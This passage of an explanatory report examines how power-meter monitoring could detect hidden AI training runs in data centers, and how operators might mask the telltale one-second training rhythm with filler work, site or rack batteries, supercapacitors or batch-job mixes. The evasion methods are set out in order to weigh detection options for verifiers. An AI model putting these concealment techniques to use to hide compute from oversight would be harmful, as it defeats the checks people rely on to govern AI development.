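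An extra 5 to 10 percent of energy is too little to detect with a meter alone, because the same honest work could use twice as much energy or half as much. A verifier who re-ran the declared work on the same type of GPU would have a better chance. In the tests, energy figures agreed within 2 to 3 percent across four A100s, so a 10 percent excess might stand out, but a 5 percent excess would be no larger than the team's allowance for measurement error. The figures would probably differ more across GPU models or cooling systems.

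Filler uses up a little of the energy that could otherwise go into hidden work. On Kimpson and colleagues' A100 figures, an operator who also spent 10 percent more energy on filler could still hide about 0.60 times the capacity in 16-bit work, instead of 0.66. They measured single GPUs and don't extend the limit to a whole facility.

### Batteries and wear

A site battery is the easiest of these methods to see from outside. The one in the table would take about 41 containers, which usually stand outdoors. Epoch AI researches data centers from commercial satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, and a verifier could do the same. Purchases can also become public, as xAI's did through the accounts of Tesla and SpaceX. But a battery alone is weak evidence of hiding, because honest operators buy them too.

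Only people inside the building or at the supplier would know about rack batteries. The example run would need about 10,000 units the size of the Stanford prototype. Jensen and colleagues point out that their design works without any change to the system software, so an inspector who reviewed the training code wouldn't find it. Such an inspector could find filler, because it is a program that runs on every GPU.

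An inspector with access to the GPUs could also query the wear counter on NVIDIA's smoothing circuit, though training that isn't hidden lowers its reading too. Battery control systems often record wear as well. The 160 full cycles that the example run puts through a site battery would look odd for a battery that only provides backup, but not for one used to trade electricity every day. Pairing the battery with supercapacitors would make its wear record less informative. According to *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (2026), supercapacitors can take the fast fluctuations and reduce the stress on the battery.

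A meter on the battery would record it charging and discharging every second, which would be harder to explain away because neither backup power nor demand response requires that.

Even that rhythm would not prove training, because some inference may also run in regular cycles, for example on servers that only process prompts. Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known harmless rhythms for each facility, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors. But the verifier would need access to the hardware to compile the list, and an operator who knew it could try to train at one of the listed frequencies.

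### A trace that is too flat

Disguising the one-second rhythm of training can leave a power draw that barely changes for weeks, whereas inference load rises and falls with user activity. Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026), in *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, simulated power demand using 44 million requests to language models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and 98,000 computing jobs from MIT. Inference power had a strong daily pattern and was higher and more varied on weekdays than at weekends.

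A missing daily pattern in power draw is the easiest sign to look for, because it shows up in hourly readings, which a utility may already collect for billing. Finding the cadence takes at least two readings a second.

An honest site can also have a flat power draw. If a service has more requests than it can handle, its GPUs stay busy around the clock. Operators can also fill quiet hours with batch jobs, which can wait until GPUs are free. In simulations by Majumder and colleagues, sites with a mix of live requests and batch jobs often had steadier power than sites with only one. A cheater who declared such a mix would have a plausible explanation for a steady power draw.

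Batch jobs are a weaker explanation for flat power over shorter periods. They filled the gaps over a day, but power still rose and fell noticeably within 15 minutes, because live requests can't wait. When the GPUs were heavily used, these short changes were largest at intermediate mixes of batch and live work. A trace that stays flat over both a day and 15 minutes would need another explanation, such as a battery. Majumder and colleagues left storage and cooling out of their model, so they don't show how flat the power draw of an honest site with its own battery would be.

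Imitating the daily pattern, with a rise and fall of 20 MW on either side of the average, would move about 150 MWh in and out of storage every day. That is nearly all that the example run's site battery holds, so the cheater would need a second battery to cover pauses, which would add about $2.4 million to the cost of the run.

The verifier can also test the operator's explanation. An operator who claims to fill quiet hours with batch jobs should have a record of them, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that a verifier could re-run a sample of declared work to check that it is real. This would need a trusted data center, which they call "a tall order" because both sides would have to believe that it wouldn't leak the operator's code or data.
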